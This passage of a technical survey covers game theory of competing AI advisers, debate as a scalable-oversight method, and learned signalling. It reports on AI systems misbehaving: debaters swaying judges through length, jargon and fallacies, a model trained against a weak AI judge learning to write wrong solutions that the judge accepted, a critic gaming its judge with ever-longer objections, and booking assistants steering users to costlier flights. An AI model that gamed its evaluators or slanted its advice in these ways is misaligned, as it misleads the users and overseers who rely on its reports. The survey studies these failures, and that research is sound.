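By the weighted-sum condition, the left side is at least V − c − ε, and the right side is at most the user's equilibrium payoff minus c plus ε. That payoff is therefore at least V − 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

Gradwohl and colleagues have a similar result for a receiver choosing among several committed senders, but it relies on each sender having some chance of sharing the receiver's goal exactly. The weighted-sum condition does not require this. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different payoffs. One version of its condition reverses the original by requiring each provider's payoff to be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs.

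### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum of many models' ratings comes closer to a target than the best single model. For ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, the "user" was GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge 1,000 scenarios like an ordinary person. The 100 advisers were the same model, each given a different rewording of that prompt. The best weighted sum had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best adviser. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the target was the average human rating, and the best weighted sum had about 75 per cent less error. For OpinionQA, a dataset of opinion-poll answers, they compared nine language models with individual respondents, and the best weighted sum consistently beat the best single model.

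Passing these tests is easier than meeting the condition itself. The tests average squared error over cases, while ε is the largest error in any case, so a weighted sum could do well on average and still be badly wrong about one important action. The ETHICS test also used the same model for the user and the advisers.

The simple average, which weights every adviser equally, did worse than the best single adviser on MovieLens. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold because each developer aims at the user's goal and misses in its own random way. If these advisers had missed in that way, the simple average should have done very well. The advisers seem to have shared errors that unequal weights could partly correct.

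Collina and colleagues also simulated the version with a trial, using three small games with up to five or six advisers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user got at least V − 2ε, and often more. In most cases, adding a second adviser helped significantly.

One of these games shows how competition can make advisers honest even though none of them prefers honesty. The user can take a safe action worth 0.78 in every state, or the best action for the current state, which is worth 0.92. All five advisers get 0.70 from the safe action. Three of them get 0.95 from the best action in their own favourite state and 0.10 in the other two states. The remaining two advisers always get 0.10 from it.

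If the three states are equally likely, all five advisers would rather the user always played safe. But the first adviser gains by revealing its favourite state, because the user then selects that adviser. The second can get the user to switch by revealing both that state and its own favourite, which raises the second adviser's average payoff from 0.50 to 0.58. The third then gains by revealing everything, and the user gets 0.92. The weighted-sum condition is sufficient for honest advice, but this game shows that it is not necessary, because the condition fails badly here.

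### Shared errors, isolated advisers and users who can't judge

Competition can't correct a mistake that every adviser makes. If all the medical models learned from the same flawed trial, even an honest one would repeat its false conclusion. Weighting the advisers' answers differently also can't remove a bias they all share.

Averaging out even independent errors takes many advisers. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough if each adviser's payoff equals the user's plus independent noise. With ten actions, ten states and equal weights, the formula gives about 1,660 advisers to bring ε down to 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, far more than the number of independent developers of leading models.

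*SLMJury* (2026) measured how shared errors limit panels of language models that judge whether answers are correct. If the errors of K judges have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their combined error is proportional to (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. With ρ at 0.5, a panel of any size keeps more than half the variance of a single judge. The best three-judge panel drawn from the top five models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best judge alone, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

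The advisers must also take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted and 0 for a conviction. The lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so the weighted-sum condition holds.

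Suppose each lawyer chooses a policy as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, so that the judge is just willing to acquit. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without advice, compared with 2 under full information. These policies are not an equilibrium, because a prosecutor who knew the defence's policy could double their average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. The prosecutor could get even more, almost 5/3, by flagging all the guilty and nearly all the innocent as guilty, but the defence would then gain by revealing the truth. In every equilibrium, the judge averages 2. Users may therefore gain little from consulting several models if each company designs its model as though it were the only one.

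Finally, the user must be able to tell which adviser helps more. Suppose one adviser is right 65 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. To detect this difference reliably, a standard statistical test needs about 1,500 separate cases with known outcomes for each adviser. A hospital might collect that many, but a patient choosing a chatbot won't. Advisers will compete to sound good if users choose them on that basis.

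### Collusion

In the original drug example, an agreement between the two models would do no harm, because their total payoff is highest when the doctor is always right. Suppose instead that A's company gets 4 for each prescription of its drug and B's company gets 1. The weighted-sum condition still holds, with weights of 1/5 and 4/5. But when B is the better drug, prescribing it brings the companies 3 in total, while prescribing A brings them 4. A's company could pay B's company 2.5 per such patient to keep quiet, and each would gain 0.5. The doctor would then prescribe A to everyone and be right 60 per cent of the time.

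Competing advisers can also reveal less than colluding ones would. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. In their example, each of two drug companies can reveal only the quality of its own drug. For any given customer, each drug is good with probability 1/5. Half of the customers always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely to be good than bad. The table shows the share of all customers who buy from company 1, then from company 2.

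| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals quality |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals quality | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, because information about its own drug usually sends customers to its rival. If the companies merged, they would reveal the quality of both drugs and sell to 68 per cent of customers instead of 50.

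Gentzkow and Kamenica show that this cannot happen exactly when each sender, whatever the others reveal, can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. Under this condition, no equilibrium is less informative than collusion, whatever the senders want. An equilibrium may still be neither more nor less informative, since many policies cannot be ranked this way. Drug companies meet the condition if each can commission trials that cover both drugs.

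The advisers in Collina and colleagues' model all see the same facts. A shopping assistant that knows its own company's product return rates, but not its rival's, is more like the companies in the table. *Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that timing also matters, because competing senders reveal less when they release information over time than when they all choose their policies at once.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

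A single committed sender can find its best policy with a linear programme. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that when there is a second sender, whose policy is fixed and known, finding the first sender's best policy is NP-hard, and so is finding a very close approximation. Each message from the second sender leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the first sender has to design one policy that works across many different beliefs.

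Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. But when the receiver has a single best action in each state, it is an equilibrium for every sender to reveal everything, because no sender can change what the receiver does by changing its own strategy alone. Hossain and colleagues show that other equilibria can exist, and they trained neural networks to find approximate equilibria that the senders prefer.

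The theorems about competition describe what happens once advisers have reached an equilibrium. Companies that adjust their models by trial and error may take a long time to reach one, and small games with five advisers provide little evidence about how long.

### Debate as a game between two senders

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge pick the winner. Each system's only goal is to win, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Irving and his colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because a lie should be easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

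Such debaters do not satisfy the weighted-sum condition. Their payoffs depend on which answer the judge picks, regardless of which is true, so no weighted sum of them rewards the truth. The two drug models satisfied the condition only because each model's payoff also gave a little weight to the patients' welfare.

The argument for debate has to rest on the competition between the debaters. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui prove that committed senders with opposed interests typically reveal the state fully in every equilibrium. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right and neither debater reveals anything. One debater could win 98 per cent of the debates by switching to a policy that leaves the judge 51 per cent confident in that debater's answer 98 per cent of the time and refutes the answer the other 2 per cent. The opponent would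 respond by revealing more, and neither debater's position is secure until the judge knows the truth. Collina and colleagues point out that the theorem requires the judge to have a different best action in every state, which is impossible when there are more states than actions.

Without commitment or proof, each debater would always argue for its own side, and the judge would learn nothing. Debate therefore depends on claims the judge can check, with each debater pointing out which of the other's claims to check.

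A judge who sees less than the debaters fits the basic model directly. In several early experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, so the story was the state and quotations from it were evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in this setting debate could beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so some of it probably came from the debaters finding the right passages.

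### Experiments on debate

Elasky and colleagues tested debate when nothing was hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic no better than the judge at telling right from wrong has little to add. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference.

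People can also benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Because the debate group happened to start lower, the difference of about 9 points in final accuracy is probably a better guide to the benefit than the 16-point rise. Groups of judges who voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, were right 65.3 per cent of the time.

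Results for AI judges were mixed. When given no beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent for panels that mixed different models, but it didn't help panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

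A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case meant to have a lasting influence. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, and the researchers applied them equally often to the true and the false accusation. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

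The contest also changes when the debaters learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker, fixed AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic that earned whatever the solver lost kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when the reward came from the correct answers.

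This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A 150-word limit prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake.

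## Agents that learn to signal by trial and error

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write long objections because the judge kept rewarding them. An adviser that learns from reward adopts whatever messages earn reward with its receiver, and the receiver is often learning too. In small games, researchers can compare what such pairs learn with what the theory predicts.

### Why learning is harder than solving the game

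A committed professor who knows the share of strong students and the recruiter's payoffs can compute the best letter policy with a linear programme. A learning professor starts without this knowledge, so they try different letters, see whom the recruiter hires, and repeat what worked.

If the recruiter's behaviour never changed, this would be an ordinary single-agent learning problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the exact condition, which is that all the other agents keep fixed policies. When both agents learn at once, each one's best policy keeps changing, and the usual guarantees that learning will succeed no longer apply.

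Early noise makes learning harder. Suppose the professor begins by sending the message "1" for half of the strong students and half of the weak ones. The messages carry no information, so the recruiter learns never to hire. The professor then gets a reward of 0 whatever it sends, so it can't learn which messages work better. Small improvements don't help, because the recruiter should hire on "1" only if the professor sends it for at least twice the share of strong students as of weak ones. If the professor moves towards honesty at the same rate for both groups, it has to send "1" for two thirds of the strong students and one third of the weak ones before hiring makes sense.

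Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why learning agents in general can fail to start communicating. Even if a sender's messages carry a little information, a receiver that has a single best policy without advice should ignore them when they are close enough to random. Programmers also often reward agents for behaving randomly so that they keep exploring, which pushes the sender back towards random messages.

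In the Crawford-Sobel game, by contrast, the learning sender that Calvano and colleagues studied stopped babbling when it shared the receiver's goal. The receiver in that game could adjust its action slightly after a slightly informative message, while a recruiter can only hire or not hire.

Noise can also make agents too cautious. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two agents with the same payoff each choose one of three actions. They get 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They get −20 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. Against a partner that still acts at random, the first action averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3 = −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Both learners therefore settle on the third action and get 4 instead of 10.

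A larger channel would not get two silent agents to communicate, because silence is an equilibrium whatever the channel's size. Eccles and colleagues instead rewarded the speaker for sending different messages in different situations, and the listener for acting differently after different messages. In one task, two agents each saw one handwritten digit and the listener had to name the sum. The additional rewards made it easier for the agents to start communicating. But these agents shared a goal. If the speaker is biased, the listener's reward looks risky, because it encourages the listener to react to messages whether or not they help.

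### Markov signalling games

Lin and colleagues introduced the Markov signalling game in 2023 to train senders whose interests differ from the receiver's. It extends the basic model to a sequence of steps. At each step, the sender sees the full state s, while the receiver sees only part of it, o. The sender sends a message m, and the receiver takes an action a. Both then get rewards, and the action affects the next state.

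Let φ be the sender's policy and π the receiver's. Let W(s, a) be the total reward that the sender can expect from this step onwards if the receiver takes action a in state s. Lin and colleagues adjust the sender's parameters in the direction of what they call the signalling gradient:

average of W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(m | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, m)]

The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes with each of the sender's parameters. The first term is standard in reinforcement learning and makes a message more likely in situations where it led to high rewards. Lin and colleagues added the second term, which measures how a change in the message would change the receiver's action.

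Lin and colleagues argue that the first term alone gives a biased estimate. This seems wrong when the receiver's policy is fixed and the sender picks from a fixed list of messages, because the sender's parameters then affect the outcome only through how often it sends each message, which the first term already counts in full. The second term is nonzero only if the message varies smoothly with the parameters, which they achieve with a smooth approximation of the random choice. The two terms then largely measure the same effect, so the second may help mainly by making the estimate less noisy. Neither term, as they use it, covers how the messages change what the receiver later learns.

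Computing the second term also requires access to the receiver's internal workings during training. A developer who trains both programs has that access, but a developer building an adviser for other people's programs would have to train it with a substitute receiver.

The other part of the method gives the receiver a reason to listen. Ordinary obedience constraints apply to recommended actions. Lin and colleagues argue that recommendations suit learning agents badly, because the receiver can only obey or ignore them and many early ones are wrong. Their extended obedience constraints cover messages of any kind. For every pair of messages m and m′, they require that

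Σ d(s) × φ(m | s, o) × [π(a | o, m) − π(a | o, m′)] × W_R(s, a) ≥ 0, summed over all states and actions.

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs, and W_R is the receiver's expected total reward. After message m, the receiver must do at least as well with its usual response to m as with its usual response to m′. Training penalizes the sender whenever it violates one of these constraints.

In the letter game, suppose the recruiter happens to hire slightly more often after "1" than after "0", by a margin Δ. If the professor sends "1" for a share x of strong students and a share y of weak ones, the constraint for "1" becomes

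Δ × (x − 2y)/3 ≥ 0.

Random letters, with x = y = 1/2, violate the constraint. The penalty therefore pushes x up and y down until y is at most half of x, and the recruiter starts to benefit from its accidental habit. If the recruiter responded identically to both messages, Δ would be 0 and the constraint would have no effect, so the method needs some small difference in the recruiter's responses to start from.

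### Silence, honesty or the sender's optimum

Lin and colleagues tried five methods on the letter game, including DIAL, a 2016 method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues that passes the receiver's learning signal back to the sender. The payoffs below are the theoretical values for the outcome each method reached.

| Method | Outcome | Professor, recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient | Silence | 0, 0 |
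| Signalling gradient | Silence | 0, 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Standard gradient with constraints | Sender's optimum | nearly 2/3, nearly 0 |
| Signalling gradient with constraints | Sender's optimum | nearly 2/3, nearly 0 |

DIAL's professor was honest because the method trains the sender to serve the receiver's reward and makes no use of the sender's own.

The two failures probably have a deeper cause than early noise. Calvano and colleagues explain that their learning sender can only engage in cheap talk because, when it tries a different message, the receiver can't tell that it is experimenting and responds as usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show the sender how a lasting change would affect its credibility. The same applies to a professor trained with either gradient alone, and in the letter game, cheap talk always ends with the professor conveying no information.

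The constraints therefore seem to take the place of commitment. Someone still has to impose the penalty, although Lin and colleagues present their method as not needing the commitment assumption. Without the penalty, a professor would gain by recommending everyone once the recruiter had learned to trust the letters.

They also expect a trained sender to persuade any rational receiver it meets later. In this game, the two would first need to share a code, and the code differed between training runs. If a professor met a recruiter trained on the opposite code, the recruiter would hire the students the professor didn't recommend and reject the rest. When the professor uses the strategy that is optimal for the sender, the students without a recommendation are half of the weak ones, so the recruiter would get −1/3 per student on average until it learned the new code.

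In the letter game, the constraints determined the outcome, and the second term of the gradient made no visible difference. But Lin and colleagues found the signalling gradient essential in a longer game, Reaching Goals. The receiver moves for 50 steps around a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells that contains one red and one green apple. The sender's goal is for the receiver to reach the red apple, while the receiver's goal is to reach the green one. The receiver sees only its own position. Each apple reappears at a random place after the receiver reaches it, and at every step each agent receives a penalty that depends on the receiver's distance from that agent's apple.

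Experiments on the smaller grid also varied what the receiver could see: nothing, its own position, or its own position and the green apple. The more the receiver saw, the less reward the sender earned.

### An adviser that serves the receiver part of the time

Sreenivas and Larson studied this effect of the receiver's own observations more closely, with a simpler sender. Before each episode, the sender chooses a probability p. At every step, it recommends the receiver's best action with probability p, and otherwise the action that is best for the sender. The sender knows both agents' rewards and can compute the best policy for either. Sreenivas and Larson acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but argue that a marketplace could come close to meeting it by watching how its sellers respond over time.

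The smallest p that the receiver will accept depends on three averages. Let G be the receiver's total reward if all the advice is in its own interest, B its total if all the advice serves the sender, and N its total without advice. A receiver that follows all the advice expects pG + (1 − p)B. It does at least as well as it would alone if

pG + (1 − p)B ≥ N, which means p ≥ (N − B)/(G − B).

The sender's own reward falls as p rises, so it should choose the smallest p that satisfies this, or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. In the letter game, G = 1/3, B = −1/3 and N = 0, so p is 1/2, which gives the professor's usual optimum.

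Sreenivas and Larson first tested learning on the letter game. The professor chose among 63 letter policies and kept each choice for 50 students, and the recruiter saw the policy before responding, so the professor was committed by design. Over 100 trials of 200,000 students each, the professor's reward averaged 0.54 and the recruiter's 0.06. The professor used two policies most. Under one, it recommended all the strong students and 45 per cent of the weak. The other swapped the letters' meanings. The professor gave the "recommended" letter to none of the strong students and 55 per cent of the weak, and a recruiter who knew the policy hired the students without it.

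A receiver usually has to estimate the sender's policy from experience instead. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers a committed sender facing such a receiver. Suppose a recruiter looks up twenty past weak students and trusts the professor's letters only if at most ten of those students were recommended. A professor who recommends half of the weak students passes this check 59 per cent of the time and averages a payoff of 0.39 per student. Recommending only 35 per cent of them raises the pass rate to 95 per cent and the professor's average payoff to 0.54. It also raises the recruiter's average payoff from 0 to about 0.09. A sender that wants receivers to learn its policy quickly therefore has a reason to stay well inside the obedience constraint.

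### Apples and diamonds

The main experiments used a 10 × 10 grid with one apple and one diamond. Each object reappears elsewhere after the receiver collects it. The receiver gets one point per apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender sees the whole grid but can't move.

An angle θ measures how far the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. The sender gets cos θ points per apple and sin θ per diamond. At 0 degrees it earns points only for apples, like the receiver. At 45 degrees it gets 0.71 points for either object, and at 90 degrees it earns points only for diamonds. At 180 degrees it loses a point for every apple and gains nothing from diamonds.

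With low visibility, the receiver sees the cells next to it, about a tenth of the grid. With high visibility, it sees five cells in each direction, about half of the grid on average. At each step it can follow the advice or act alone. When it acts alone, it moves towards the nearest apple it can see, or at random if it sees none. The sender learned which p to use, while the receiver learned when to follow. These are the average rewards over ten trials:

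| Angle | Low visibility: receiver, sender | High visibility: receiver, sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.72, 53.72 | 53.67, 53.67 |
| 30° | 45.24, 50.31 | 48.64, 43.05 |
| 45° | 33.24, 49.54 | 46.59, 32.20 |
| 60° | 11.00, 49.35 | 43.29, 18.16 |
| 90° | −6.26, 47.67 | 35.34, −3.42 |
| 180° | −6.22, −35.38 | 31.83, −74.83 |

Without advice, the receiver gets a reward of −20.81 with low visibility and 11.69 with high visibility. Rewards can be negative because both agents get about 21 less than their points for collected objects. Sreenivas and Larson don't explain this deduction.

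Between 0 and 90 degrees, the disagreement did more harm to the agent with less control. With low visibility, the receiver's reward fell by 60 points and the sender's by 6. With high visibility, the sender's reward fell by 57 points and the receiver's by 18.

The receiver's own observations therefore protect it, but they also make a friendly adviser less valuable. At 0 degrees, advice improved on acting alone by 74.5 points with low visibility and 42.0 with high. At 90 degrees, the gains were 14.6 and 23.7. Better observations may not protect the receiver in every setting, since a recruiter with a more accurate interview can end up worse off when the professor adjusts the letters to it.

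The formula for p explains some of this pattern. With fully honest advice, the receiver collected about 4 diamonds by accident. By symmetry, a receiver that followed all the advice of a diamond-seeking sender should collect about 4 apples, so B is about 4 − 21 = −17. With low visibility, B is greater than N, so the sender can set p to 0. With high visibility, p would have to be at least (11.69 + 17)/(53.67 + 17), or about 0.4. In the experiments, the sender mostly chose p = 0 with low visibility. With high visibility, it chose larger values, at least when the angle was below 90 degrees.

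The formula predicts that a sender that has to make concessions will leave the receiver with no more than N, but with high visibility the receiver got far more than N at every angle. The derivation assumes that the receiver follows all of the advice or none of it, whereas in the experiment the receiver could ignore the sender when an apple was in view and follow the advice otherwise.

### Why an opposed sender still helped

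At 180 degrees, where the sender loses whenever the receiver gains, the receiver still did better with the sender's advice than it would have alone, by 14.6 points with low visibility and 20.1 with high visibility. In theory, such an adviser should neither help nor harm the receiver. Sreenivas and Larson don't explain the result.

The receiver ended up above its baseline, so some of the advice must have helped it. This is probably because it searched so poorly on its own. With no apple in view, it moved at random and often retraced its steps, whereas the sender's advice gave it a destination. With low visibility, it collected 68 diamonds per episode, and although neither agent gained from them, it could pick up apples that came into view on the way.

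Another version of the experiment supports this. Sreenivas and Larson gave the receiver a better search method, in which it explores the grid systematically when it sees no apple. Without advice, this receiver scored −11.09 with low visibility and 22.33 with high visibility. With an opposed sender it scored −9.49 and 24.19, so the gain shrank to less than 2 points in both cases. The gain with high visibility could easily be due to chance, given how much the results varied between trials.

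The sender would probably have scored higher by staying silent. With low visibility, the unaided receiver seems to have collected almost no apples, which would have left the sender with about −21 instead of −35.38. But the sender could not stay silent or give random advice. It could only mix directions that were best for the receiver with directions that were supposed to be best for itself. The opposed sender therefore seems to have helped because of these restrictions and because the receiver was weak. A sender free to choose any message should be able to avoid helping.

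### Charging for advice

In a second set of experiments, the sender could sell its advice. Before each episode, it proposed a contract that set p and the share c of the receiver's reward that it would take. If the receiver accepted, the sender got its own reward plus that share, and the receiver kept the rest. If the receiver refused, it acted alone for the whole episode. Sreenivas and Larson assume that someone enforces both parts of the contract, so the sender can't sell honest advice and then deliver something else.

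A large enough share makes honest advice worthwhile for the sender. Let G_S and B_S be the sender's own rewards when all the advice serves the receiver and when all of it serves the sender. Switching from selfish to honest advice loses the sender B_S − G_S, but raises its income from the contract by c(G − B). Honesty is therefore better for the sender if

c > (B_S − G_S)/(G − B).

In the letter game, the right-hand side is (1 − 1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1, so any share smaller than the recruiter's whole reward is not enough. Contracts made little difference in this game, raising the professor's average reward from 0.54 to 0.55 and lowering the recruiter's from 0.06 to 0.02.

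In the grid world they changed a lot:

| Angle | Low visibility: receiver, sender | High visibility: receiver, sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.31, 78.49 | 20.13, 80.95 |
| 30° | 3.44, 83.07 | 17.45, 70.52 |
| 45° | 5.52, 69.26 | 20.78, 56.67 |
| 60° | 3.76, 50.46 | 23.55, 34.01 |
| 90° | −3.42, 34.78 | 20.15, 6.47 |
| 180° | −8.37, −33.91 | 11.26, −55.03 |

Adding payment reduced the receiver's reward most where the two agents' interests matched. At 0 degrees with low visibility, the reward fell from 53.72 to 6.31. The sender had no reason to give bad advice with or without payment; the reward fell because the sender now charged for advice it had previously given for free.

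The receiver's reward without advice limits the share, c, that the sender can take. With high visibility, the receiver gets 11.69 alone and 53.67 with honest advice, so it should accept only if (1 − c) × 53.67 is at least 11.69, which means c can be at most 0.78. The sender could choose only multiples of 0.2, and it usually asked for 0.6, which should leave the receiver about 21. With low visibility, the receiver gets −20.81 alone, so it is better off accepting even if the sender takes its whole reward, and the sender asked for 0.8 or more.

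These contracts moved reward from one agent to the other, but they also reduced the total at 0 degrees and low visibility. The number of apples fell from 75 to 64, and the two agents' combined reward fell from 107 to 85. Perhaps the receiver rejected some offers that would have helped it, or learned more slowly when it kept little of what it earned.

The option to charge did not always help the sender. At 90 degrees with low visibility, its reward fell from 47.67 to 34.78. Calculated from the numbers of objects collected in the experiment without contracts, the threshold for honest advice there is about 1.07, which is more than the receiver's whole reward. Charging for selfish advice would not help either, because the receiver's reward under such advice is negative and the sender would take on a share of the loss. The best offer is selfish advice at no charge, which was already available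 without contracts, so the drop in the sender's reward must come from imperfect learning. The sender had 36 offers to try instead of 6 values of p, and the receiver had to learn which offers to accept.

With the receiver that searched systematically, the sender's average was lower with contracts more often, in six of the twelve combinations of angle and visibility, though some of the differences were tiny. This receiver also kept more of its reward. At 0 degrees with low visibility, it was left with 24.91 instead of 6.31. Its reward without advice was still negative there, so the limit on the price can't explain the improvement. Sreenivas and Larson report that this receiver tended to reject exploitative contracts.

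Results from a grid with two kinds of object and a sender with a handful of options can't predict what a marketplace would charge its sellers. However, the rewards from the contracts suggest that a receiver should consider the price of advice as well as its honesty, since the lowest price did not come with the closest agreement.

### Receivers that hold out for better terms

A contract that the receiver can only accept or refuse favours whoever proposes it, and so does a committed letter policy. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate two advantages that a committed sender usually has, knowing the state and making the first and only offer. They argue that most of the sender's power comes from the second advantage, and that this advantage disappears in repeated dealings unless something binds the sender to its offer.

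In the letter game, if the professor recommends all the strong students and a share q of the weak ones, with q at most 1/2, the professor gets (1 + 2q)/3 and the recruiter gets (1 − 2q)/3. These payoffs add up to 2/3, so q only determines how that total is divided. Both get 0 if the recruiter refuses to hire. The standard bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two gains. That product is largest at q = 0, where the letters are honest and each side gets 1/3.

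To get there, the recruiter would have to turn down students it would gain from hiring. Lin and colleagues had noted in their 2023 paper that a recruiter might do this to force the professor to be more honest later. With q at 0.45, the recruiter loses 1/30 of a point on average with each refusal, and the professor loses 19/30. If refusing eventually produced honest letters, the recruiter would gain 3/10 per student from then on, so each of those students would make up for nine refusals. The closer the professor gets to its optimum, the less the recruiter loses by refusing.

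A receiver that responds only to its immediate reward will never try this, because it would have to consider that the sender is learning from its refusals. The 2023 paper suggests that the sender can prevent such resistance by leaving the receiver a larger gain. The researchers required a minimum margin in the constraints, and the professor's letters became more honest as they raised it to about 0.15.

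## Language models advising under a conflict of interest

The agents in the letter and grid games started without a language and kept whatever earned reward. A language model already has a language and habits from its training, which usually didn't cover the particular conflict of interest it faces as an adviser. Experiments on how models behave under such conflicts seem to contradict each other. In an abstract game, models revealed almost everything they knew, but as booking assistants, related models often steered users towards flights that were twice as expensive.

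### The true value plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in the Crawford-Sobel game. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rules, and wrote one short message. The researchers used five levels of bias and three main prompts: one that was neutral, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed accuracy and honesty. With two further prompts, they collected 39,569 messages. They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the pooled results because 16 per cent of its replies broke the required format.

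They then fitted a receiver to the logged messages and states and measured what share of the uncertainty about the state the messages removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

For the four positive biases, the models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. They revealed less as the bias grew, but the decline was much smaller than in theory. Telling them to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

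They scored so high because they typically announced s + b, and a receiver that knows b can subtract it to recover s. A receiver that accepts the number as s chooses b too high, which is the sender's ideal outcome. More generally, a receiver that believes the bias is g chooses s + b − g, so it loses (b − g)² and the sender loses g². When b is 0.12, a receiver that guesses 0.05 chooses 0.07 too high, and one that guesses 0.24 chooses 0.12 too low, which is as large an error as accepting the number as s.

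The paper's title calls these advisers truthful, which seems generous. With b at 0.01, so few messages departed from s + b that more than 98 per cent of the numbers sent under the honesty prompt were inflated, even if every exception came from that prompt. A selfish sender would announce s + b if it expected to be believed. This is one step above plain honesty on the scale Cai and Wang used to classify people. To correct for the exaggeration, a receiver needs to know the bias or have a record of past messages and outcomes, and someone asking a chatbot a single question usually has neither.

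### Ability and inclination

The models might have failed to play the equilibrium because they couldn't work it out. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues added a prompt that gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. With b at 0.12, for example, there are two intervals, and a correct message would place the state either between 0 and 0.26 or between 0.26 and 1.

Gemini 3.5 Flash named the correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias. The figures were 65 to 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 27 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 20 to 45 for Kimi-K3. These four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) almost never named the correct interval.

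The last prompt gave a number that was too high by two, and no equilibrium can have that number. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and named the true interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 may therefore have worked out the equilibrium when it had the correct number, or it may have applied a standard formula, which probably appears in its training data, to whatever number it was given.

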